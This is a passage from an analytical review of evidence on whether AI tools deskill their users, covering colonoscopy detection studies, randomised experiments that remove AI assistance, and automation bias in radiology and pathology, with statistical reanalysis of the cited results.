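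The result looks less decisive if we count doctors instead of colonoscopies, as with the four Polish centres. Three of the six experienced doctors improved and three declined. The average change was a rise of 0.5 points, with an interval from −7.1 to 8.0, so a loss as large as the Polish one remains possible. This was also a before-and-after study with no control group, although Pedersen and colleagues call it a trial.

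The Norwegian doctors used the software much more than the Polish doctors did, in about 180 colonoscopies each. If skill fades as use accumulates, they should have lost more of it. But the experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Any who paid it little attention were unlikely to come to depend on it.

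The measure could also have hidden a loss because it excludes polyps under 5 mm. In Poland, the rate of advanced adenomas held steady, which suggests that any loss there mostly involved smaller growths. A temporary loss could also have passed before it was measured, since the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after the average one in the software phase.

The difference between the Norwegian odds ratio of 0.93 and the adjusted Polish odds ratio of 0.69 is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p is about 0.07, before further allowance for clustering).

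Research on trainees concerns how people acquire skill, though it is also sometimes cited as reassurance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors had an ADR of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. With three doctors in each group, the result depends heavily on which doctors were in which group. If doctors' true rates vary with a standard deviation of five points, a four-point gap between the groups would be unremarkable. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials, calls unaided performance after such training the priority for future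 research.

Some hospitals have also tracked their adenoma detection rate for months or years after introducing AI. If the software was on for most of those colonoscopies, a steady rate can't show whether doctors could still detect adenomas as well without it.

### Are the control groups in AI trials deskilled?

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials randomising patients may overstate the software's benefit, because the doctors who examine the control patients also use AI on other patients.

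A trial that randomises patients measures the software's gain over doctors who have never used it plus whatever exposed doctors lose when it is off. In COLO-DETECT, a trial at 12 English hospitals described in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, ADR was 56.6% with AI and 48.4% without, a gap of 8.2 points. If the control doctors had lost six points, as in Poland, the software's gain would be only 2.2 points.

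If the argument is right, doctors new to the software should begin a trial at their usual unaided ADR, which should then fall as they use AI more, so the gap between the groups should widen over the trial. Researchers who hold trial data could check this by comparing control patients examined early in the trial with those examined later.

A trial in which the control doctors have no AI avoids the problem. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at American Veterans Health Administration facilities, some of which were randomly chosen to receive the devices. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports the results from more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with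 devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without them, so the devices added about 4.9 percentage points.

This is hard to reconcile with a six-point loss in control groups. COLO-DETECT used the same device, GI Genius, and its control patients had a similar adenoma detection rate (ADR). If the device's real gain were only 2.2 points, the Veterans facilities could have gained no more than that.

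A smaller loss is possible. Suppose that doctors at the Veterans facilities used the device in a share p of colonoscopies and worked unaided, with the loss d, in the rest. The facilities' overall gain would then be

p × g − (1 − p) × d = 4.9

Combining this with g + d = 8.2 gives

d = 8.2 × p − 4.9

The loss, d, would be 3.3 points if the doctors always used the device and zero if they used it 60% of the time. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who were free to choose turned the software on in 52% of cases, so there may be no loss. The calculation assumes that the device works equally well in England and America, and the 8.2-point gap has its own margin of error. The calculation can therefore rule out a large loss more reliably than it can measure a small one.

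Non-randomised studies seem to support Budzyń and colleagues. A 2024 meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues, which shares at least two authors with the Polish study, found no significant difference in ADR between colonoscopies with and without AI in routine practice. In many such studies, the comparison colonoscopies took place before the software arrived, so it could not yet have deskilled the doctors. If randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because their control doctors are deskilled, these studies should find a smaller benefit.

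But they would also find less if doctors often left the software off, or if the patients changed. Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, suggest two more possible reasons, better bowel preparation in trials and doctors' awareness of being monitored. Their study of a Melbourne hospital shows how much before-and-after results can vary. ADR rose from 29.0% to 41.9% among four doctors who used the software most of the time, and went from 64.2% to 58.1% among two who always used it. The later patients were almost four years older on average, and regression to the mean could also have brought the two groups' rates closer together.

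Other before-and-after comparisons vary just as widely. *Artificial intelligence-aided colonoscopy does not increase cancer detection* (Gotkine, 2022) reports an Israeli study of 30 gastroenterologists whose ADR was lower with AI than in the six months before it. A deskilled control group can't explain that result, because the comparison colonoscopies came first. By contrast, *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News) describes an American study of health records in which adenoma detection doubled, from 1.8% of patients in 2015–2019 to 3.6% in 2022–2025. Muhammad Ali Butt, who led that study, said that too much else had changed to attribute all of the increase to AI.

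Patel and colleagues therefore give good reason not to expect gains in ordinary clinics as large as those in trials, but their work can't show why the gains are smaller. Some randomised trials also find no benefit. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) found an ADR of 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without it among experienced endoscopists. If the doctors treating the control patients had been badly deskilled, even useless software should have appeared to help. With only 497 patients, though, the margin of error on the difference is about 8.5 points either way.

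ACCEPT, the trial from which the Polish study took its data, could provide better evidence. According to CORDIS, its first phase had more than 1,000 participants, and an unpublished interim analysis in September 2022 supported expanding the trial. Calafiore mentions a large European cluster-randomised trial, still under way in June 2026, that fits ACCEPT's description. Because ACCEPT switches AI on and off by day, the same doctors do its control colonoscopies, so its results will be open to the objection that Budzyń and colleagues raise against other trials. But its records would also show whether screening patients' ADR on AI-off days fell as the doctors gained experience with the software.

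### How the Polish and Japanese studies might both be right

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes the research on deskilling as inconsistent. The Polish and Japanese results differ most for the better doctors. In Poland, ADR fell most at the centres where it was highest to begin with, while in Japan the doctors with high detection rates did best. The amount of unaided practice doesn't explain the difference, because doctors in both countries did roughly half of the colonoscopies studied without AI.

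The two studies could both be right if doctors slacken when the software is new and then recover, which would make the Polish result real but temporary. The Polish study covers about the first three months, and the Japanese study covers three years. Three months of the Japanese data would contain about 196 unaided colonoscopies. A six-point dip over those months would lower the CUSUM total by about 12, which would be easy to overlook on a curve that varies by 21 over the whole study. No study has yet followed the same doctors closely enough to detect both a dip and a recovery.

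More likely, detection fell in Poland and held up in Japan, but AI caused little or none of the Polish fall. The waiting-list patients and chance could account for much of it. A loss of one or two percentage points caused by AI would fit the Polish data and be too small for the Japanese or Norwegian studies to detect.

The centres could test these explanations with records they probably already have. The most useful figures would be monthly unaided ADR in Japan, starting just before the software was introduced, and unaided ADR in Poland after screening resumed in December 2022. If the Polish rate returned to about 28% in similar patients while the doctors were still using AI on other days, the earlier drop was either temporary or not a loss of skill.

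## Randomised experiments that take the AI away

Researchers have randomly assigned students, software engineers and people recruited online to work with or without AI, then tested all of them without it. Several papers cite these experiments alongside the Polish study, but no colonoscopy study so far has used this design.

### The trial that would answer the question

Researchers would start with experienced endoscopists who had never used detection software and measure how well each one performed. They would randomly assign half of the doctors to use the software for six months and the other half to work without it. They would then test every doctor with the software off, on the same recorded colonoscopies and on a few weeks of real patients. Everyone would work without the software for another three months and take a second test, to see whether any loss of skill had gone away.

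The size of the trial depends on how small a loss it should detect. For two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the standard formula is

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall in ADR from 28% to 25%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1875) / 0.0009

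or about 3,400 colonoscopies in each group. A fall from 28% to 22%, as large as the Polish one, would need only about 800, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

These figures don't allow for clustering. If doctors' true rates vary with a standard deviation of five points, the intraclass correlation is 0.05²/(0.28 × 0.72), or about 0.012. With 100 test colonoscopies per doctor, the design effect is about 2.2, so each group needs roughly 7,500 colonoscopies by 75 doctors. Even with unlimited colonoscopies per doctor, the trial would need about 42 doctors in each group. Measuring every doctor beforehand would reduce these numbers by accounting for lasting differences between doctors. Still, the Polish study had 19 doctors in total, and the Norwegian study had six experienced doctors.

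Using recordings would make the trial much smaller, because most real patients have no adenoma to find, but researchers can choose recordings that show one. Suppose doctors normally spot 70% of the polyps in a difficult set. If that rate fell by the same proportion as a drop from 28% to 25%, they would spot 62.5%. Detecting that difference would take about 620 viewings per group before adjusting for clustering, plus some recordings without polyps so that doctors can't assume every recording contains one.

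### Minutes of AI use, then a test

The largest experiments that take AI away are about school arithmetic. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot in a sidebar that gave the answer on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

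Much of that gap may come from differences in who remained in each group. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they can become different if people drop out or researchers exclude them for reasons connected with the treatment. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. In the control group this removed people who were bad at fractions, but in the AI group such people could pass by asking the AI for the answers. This rule and an attention check reduced the control group from 163 to 120, but the AI group only from 191 to 185.

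If the researchers had excluded the same share of both groups, the AI group would have lost about 50 people instead of six. So it kept about 44 people whose counterparts in the control group were excluded. If those 44 solved 20% of the test problems, the rest of the AI group solved about 69%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 17 percentage points to five or six.

The researchers fixed the problem in their second experiment, which had 667 participants. They excluded people based on a short pretest without AI, which removed similar shares of the two groups (12% and 13%). The AI group then solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 12 points for the difference. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but chance could easily explain that. A third experiment, on reading comprehension,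 had 201 participants and found larger gaps. The AI group answered 76% of the test questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

Across the three experiments, 644 people were in the AI groups and 578 in the control groups. If everyone had an equal chance of being in either, a difference this large would arise only about 6% of the time. More people may have quit when they learned that they would have to work alone, and the researchers may have counted only those who stayed. People in the control groups would then have been more persistent on average from the start. The paper's attrition checks cover exclusions but not people who quit. Chance is also a reasonable explanation for the difference, so it casts only a small doubt on the results.

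The test also slightly favoured the control group. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem, so people who had solved it themselves could partly rely on memory.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, used a similar task and found a smaller difference. Their 704 British participants practised on ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. Those who had practised with an ordinary AI assistant got 62% right, compared with 65% for those who had practised alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dropout can't have distorted the result much, because only five of the 720 people recruited failed to finish and the researchers excluded 11 more.

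This result is compatible with the six-point loss that Liu and colleagues found. A simple calculation from the published averages gives an interval from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 5. The participants also relied on the AI less. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request, and fewer than 40% of the people who had the ordinary version ever asked for one. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers.

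That difference in use probably matters, but the evidence for it is not conclusive. In the same experiment, people who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while people who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who didn't use it at all did best, at 89%, so more able people may have asked for less help. The groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems and may have missed differences in ability.

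Maier and colleagues have better evidence, because they randomly assigned some AI users to see a short message meant to change how they used the assistant. It appeared after each practice problem and described how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their own practice. These participants later solved about 66% of the test problems, against 60% for AI users who didn't see the message. The published p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.06. People who saw the message did roughly as well as those who had never had AI, as we would expect if the message mainly restored the practice they were missing.

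The increase in skipping is the finding most relevant to the Polish doctors. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. An endoscopist who moves between days with and without AI might feel something similar. But these participants took the test moments after losing the AI, while a doctor has at least a night in between. The researchers also paid participants a flat fee and told them it didn't depend on correct answers, so people lost no money by giving up on a fraction problem. We may learn little from their behaviour about doctors who are looking for cancer.

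### Learning less is different from losing skill

Random assignment removes the main weakness of the Polish study. In the notation used earlier, the control group's results estimate N, so A − N is the effect of AI, apart from chance variation. For an experienced doctor whose detection rate would have stayed level without AI, a negative A − N would be a real loss of performance. For people who are still learning, it can mean that they improved less than they would have without AI, even if nobody got worse.

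In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. Participants first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes on puzzles in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI, and finally worked alone again. Between the two unaided phases, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 among people who never had AI and by 1.32 among those who could buy cheap hints. A − N was therefore −0.63, although both groups had improved.

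Even that difference is weak evidence. The researchers give a one-sided p-value below 0.10, and a two-sided one would be about 0.2. They put more emphasis on comparing people who asked for hints, who placed 3.42 objects per minute at the end, with people who didn't, who placed 3.86. That comparison isn't randomised, so the gap may exist because slower solvers wanted more hints. They also excluded 26 of the 150 people recruited, eight of them because their reports of AI use didn't match the logs. Excluding people for something that happened after random assignment can make the groups less alike.

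Fractions are a borderline case, because most adults learned them at school and could in principle lose that skill. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the pretest, while the control group scored one point higher. The drop may not mean they lost skill, because the final test was harder than the pretest, which had only one-step problems. Practice probably helped the control group cope with the harder questions.

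In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well software engineers learned something new. They gave 52 engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, and it would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The engineers who'd had the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. More than half of the engineers had at least seven years of coding experience, so experts in a field can also learn less about a new part of it when they have AI help.

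The effect is large but imprecise. Engineers without AI scored 4.15 points higher on a 27-point quiz, which is 15 percentage points rather than the 17 that the paper reports. The interval runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The gap was largest on debugging questions, plausibly because engineers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Everyone with AI finished the second task, but four of the 26 engineers without it ran out of time, which if anything should have lowered the control group's scores.

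Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they had worked. Four engineers who let the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, close to the control group. These groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own approach, so the difference could come from the engineers themselves rather than from how they used the AI. According to Anthropic, participants knew a quiz would follow, which may have encouraged some to learn more than they normally would at work.

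A longer trial could have trouble keeping its control group from using AI. In the first two pilot studies for this experiment, about 35% and 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin solved this by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings, but checking recordings for six months would be hard. If a quarter of the control group in the ideal trial used AI as much as the AI group, a three-point loss would look like 2.25 points, and the trial would need about 6,000 colonoscopies per group instead of 3,400. The problem would be smaller for endoscopists than for programmers, because hospitals control the detection software, whereas anyone can open a chatbot.

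School students have had longer exposure. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students AI help in maths practice sessions that made up about 15% of the curriculum in three grades. Some students used a plain version of GPT-4, and others used a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. During practice, the plain version raised scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than students who had never had access, but the tutor version largely removed this harm.

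Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports the researchers' view that students with the plain version depended on it and didn't learn the concepts deeply enough. The comparison between the two versions supports this view because it was randomised and both groups had AI. Maier and colleagues add that the students with the plain version didn't notice that their own performance had declined. This is another reason to give little weight to surveys in which professionals judge whether AI has affected their skills.

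### When the benefit remains

In some experiments, people who learned with AI did better once it was taken away than people who had learned without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, again without AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

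The exposure was about as long as in the experiment on software engineers, but the result was the opposite. The difference in tasks may explain this. The engineers had to write working code as fast as they could, which the assistant could do for them. The students were told to learn, and their pay depended on how well they did. They used AI mostly to explain concepts, and they spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes also found more rule-breaking on the first test among students with AI access, though they estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

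Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, found that practising with AI guidance improved a physical skill even after the guidance was removed. They randomly divided 24 surgical trainees in Beijing into two groups of 12, who practised stitching wounds in pig kidneys with a surgical robot. During practice, one group saw an on-screen line predicting where an expert would move the instrument next. Both groups took tests without the line at the start, halfway through and on the seventh day. In the last test, two days after the final practice session, the guided group took 310 seconds on average and the control group 383. The largest gap left in the wound was 3.5 mm for the guided group and 5.3 mm for the control group.

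The guided trainees were ahead on six of eight measures. They showed no clear improvement in the number of errors, and the researchers didn't test them again after weeks or months. Zhou and colleagues present the unguided tests as a direct response to the concern about deskilling in colonoscopy. But their trainees had less than ten hours of experience with keyhole surgery and almost no skill to lose. The trial shows that AI can help beginners acquire a skill and keep it for two days, but it didn't test how AI affects surgeons who already have that skill.

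Most of these experiments would fit a pattern in which AI harms a skill when it replaces the part of the work that builds it. The line on the screen showed the trainees where to go, but they still had to make every stitch, whereas a chatbot that solves a fractions problem leaves the user nothing to practise. Detection software is somewhere in between, because it does part of the spotting automatically but leaves the rest of the examination to the endoscopist. If the pattern holds for experts, endoscopists' ability to notice a polyp is more at risk than their ability to bring it into view.

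### When the software fails at work

A breakdown can take AI away from people who have used it for months. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied such breakdowns among customer-support agents, and Contractor and Reyes cite their study as evidence that AI can help workers learn. The agents answered customers by text chat, using software that suggested replies and occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. If the agents had come to depend on the software, their chats during these outages should have taken longer than before they had it.

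Their chats were about 15% to 25% shorter instead. Agents who lost the software about a month after getting it were hardly faster than before, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning improved most, and those who had often ignored them didn't improve. We would expect this if people learned from the suggestions.

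But this is a natural experiment, in which outages rather than researchers determined who lost the AI and when. Outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. One sign of this is that agents saved more time during outages than the 10% to 15% they saved while the software was working. Learning alone can't explain that unless the software slowed the agents down.

The outage data also measure only how long a chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. A shorter chat could mean that the agent gave up sooner, and Liu and colleagues found that people who had lost their AI did give up.

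The outage analysis also doesn't give separate results for experienced agents. It compares agents by how closely they followed the suggestions, so learning among newcomers could hide a loss among experts. While the software was working, newcomers gained most from it. Agents with more than a year in the job became no more productive, and customer ratings for the most experienced agents fell slightly.

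Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT took AI away from many programmers at once. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. During the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. This slowdown does not show deskilling, because people usually slow down when they lose a useful tool, even if they are as skilled as ever. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to compare the experienced programmers' speed during the ban with their speed before ChatGPT existed, or with the speed of similar programmers who had never used it.

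### How close these experiments come

The table compares the randomised experiments with the ideal trial.

| Experiment | Participants | Time with AI | Unaided test | Skill beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal trial | About 150 experienced endoscopists | Six months | At the end and three months later | Expert |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 people recruited online | Up to about 15 minutes | Immediately | Basic |
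| Maier and colleagues | 704 people recruited online | Ten problems | Same session | Basic |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 graduates | 20 minutes | Same session | Little or none |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately | None with this library |
| *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* | High-school students | About 15% of the maths curriculum | Later exam | Still learning |
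| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately and a week later | Little or none |
| Zhou and colleagues | 24 surgical trainees | Seven practice rounds in five days | Two days after practice | Almost none |

None of these experiments gave practising experts AI for weeks or months and then tested them without it. Sánchez's database search found no such trial among doctors either, but Sánchez's conclusion leaves out the Norwegian study, so the search may have missed others.

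Some researchers have randomised AI among working professionals but not measured their skill without it. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave teachers at a chain of Turkish schools an AI tool for preparing lessons. Their students' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, students of teachers who were weaker to begin with also scored lower on final exams. Sungu suggests that teaching quality fell because teachers were delegating work to the AI. But these results come from teaching with the AI available, so they don't show whether the teachers would now prepare worse lessons on their own.

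*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment with customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also did not measure long-run learning or deskilling, which the researchers leave to future work. Customer ratings rose most for the agents who had started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who had started with the highest. The top agents' ratings fell while they had the AI, so the cause could be that they followed mediocre suggestions rather than that they lost skill.

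Each of these trials could have tested for deskilling by also switching the AI off for everyone at the end and comparing the two groups. The American trial of detection software at Veterans Health Administration facilities offers the best opportunity, because it already has a randomised control group of practising endoscopists and its size wouldn't be the main obstacle. If the facilities with the software turned it off on randomly chosen days, researchers could compare ADR on those days with ADR at facilities that never received it. Repeating the comparison after several weeks without the software would show whether any loss was temporary.

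## Separating lost skill from trust in a wrong AI

All the experiments in the last comparison tested people after the AI was removed. In experiments on automation bias, people still have the AI and it gives them wrong answers, but reviews often present the resulting mistakes as evidence of deskilling.

In their review of AI's effects on doctors' expertise, Heudel, Crochet and Filori (2026) describe the evidence of deskilling as "consistent across specialties". Only one of their four main examples, the Polish colonoscopy study, measured doctors with the AI off, and they wrongly call it a randomised trial. Two others are experiments in which an AI gave radiologists and pathologists wrong advice. The fourth is British cervical screening, where a new test for a virus, not AI, cut laboratories' caseloads by 80–85%.

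Other papers define automation bias and deskilling in ways that overlap. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, discusses automation bias under the heading of deskilling risk. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes automation bias as including reduced vigilance "when assistance is withdrawn", which is a claim about unaided performance. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* lists automation bias as a mechanism of deskilling. It could be one, but an experiment can test this only if it also measures performance without the AI.

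### Right answers that people change

Lost skill is easiest to distinguish from trust in a wrong AI when people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) counts a mistake as automation bias only if an expert first gives a correct answer alone and then changes it to match the AI's wrong one. Unless the first answer was a lucky guess, an expert who makes this mistake has just shown that she can do the task.

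*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this definition when medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts abandoned a correct judgement 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a wrong one 29 times. The 7% understates how easily a wrong AI sways people, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Heudel and colleagues report that in pathology more than 30% of participants reversed a correct diagnosis. The two figures may be compatible, because the 30% is a share of participants, not assessments, and includes anyone who gave way even once in many cases.

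### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten mammogram readers from the British breast screening programme as they read the same 60 cases twice. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the cases without AI, then six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100.

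The researchers chose cases to include many of the software's mistakes. It had marked 26 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal cases.

Of the 14 missed cancers, the median reader found 71% (ten) without the software and 39% (five or six) with it.

This isn't evidence of deskilling. The readers had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), they also had little experience reading with AI, so they had hardly had time to lose a skill by relying on it. A third test with the software off would have shown whether they went back to finding ten cancers, but Taib and colleagues didn't run one.

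The study is strong evidence, for its size, that something about the second reading made people miss cancers. Each reader was compared with herself on identical images, so differences in skill or case mix can't explain the fall. Remembering the cases should have raised the second score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002. If the test compared each reader's two scores, that is the lowest possible value with ten readers (2/2¹⁰) and means all ten got worse.

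The reading order is a weakness, though, because everyone read without AI first. On the 14 normal cases that the software had wrongly marked, the readers cleared a median of 39% with AI, up from 21% without it. They would have done worse with AI if they had trusted every mark. Low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the software scored two marks at 35 and a third at 10, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two.

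The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone. Recalls fell by 18 percentage points on the wrongly marked normal cases. If the same reluctance lowered recalls of the missed cancers by 18 points, the missing marks would account for only 14 of the 32 points. Researchers could check how much the order mattered by having half the readers start with the software.

Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to less thorough searching. When the software had missed a cancer, the readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. That 6% drop seems too small to have nearly halved the number of cancers they found. The readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software hadn't marked them.

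### Wrong advice to trained doctors

Doctors can be misled by AI even after training on its limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

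Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the AI.

The trial randomly assigned doctors to receive the errors, so the groups should have been about equally skilled, and nobody loses a skill in 75 minutes. But both groups had AI, and the sound advice probably raised the scores of the doctors who received it. Some of the 11.6-point gap may therefore come from the benefit of sound advice rather than harm from the errors. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so, as Sánchez notes, it can't show whether the course reduced the problem.

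A follow-up trial suggests that how well doctors reason with AI advice depends a lot on what else they see on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which was again wrong in three. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A warning can't restore a lost skill, so at least some of these doctors evidently still had the skill to reason better when warned.

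Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. We wouldn't take the drop after a human expert's advice as a sign that the doctors had lost skill, so the drop after AI advice isn't good evidence of lost skill either.

### Junior and senior radiologists

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a Munich experiment in which nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. They had AI for half the scans in each session, which avoids the Nottingham study's problem with order. On ten of the scans, the software had wrongly marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

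The table compares their results with those of the mammography experiment mentioned at the start (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), which used simulated AI suggestions. In it, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions to build their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Harmless features rated "certainly" not an aneurysm, without AI | With a false AI mark |
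| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected readers fully only in Munich, where each group had three people. The mammography figures probably exaggerate the harm of wrong suggestions, because they compare them with right ones, which help readers. The Munich experiment avoids this problem because it compares wrong suggestions with no AI.

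Doctors may also follow the software without believing it. Two of the Munich radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an aneurysm the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was there, because of the legal risk. Someone who saw only their recommendations might think they couldn't tell a real aneurysm from a false alarm.

If experience does protect doctors from a wrong AI, doctors who lose skill might become easier to mislead. This is the best reason to think deskilling and automation bias are connected. But junior doctors differ from senior ones in confidence and authority as well as skill, and a resident who hasn't yet learned a skill may not respond to a wrong AI as an expert who has lost it would.

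### Why AI can mislead doctors and still help them

The Munich readers found more aneurysms with the software. Their sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% overall, and from 69% to 100% among the inexperienced readers, who were also the easiest to mislead. Kim and colleagues selected scans for the software's true and false marks rather than for aneurysms it missed, so this gain doesn't account for the danger that readers are falsely reassured when the software marks nothing.

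In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without AI. The area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate cancers from normal cases (1 is perfect), rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. The radiologists also looked at less of the breast area with AI, 9.5% instead of 11.1%, and spent longer looking at the cancers. A narrower search is therefore not by itself a sign of worse reading.

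The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced reading work by 44%. If false reassurance had been common, more cancers should have appeared between screenings in the AI group. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in that group and 1.76 in the other, although the confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. MASAI doesn't show whether the radiologists' unaided skill changed.

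These results are compatible with the Nottingham study because the balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let q be the share of cancers that the software misses and g the number of points by which it raises sensitivity for the cancers it marks. If readers lose 32 points on the missed ones, the overall change is

(1 − q) × g − q × 32

In the Nottingham cases, q was 14/40, or 35%, so g would have to be about 17 points for the software to break even. If it missed only 10% of cancers, a g of 3.6 points would be enough.

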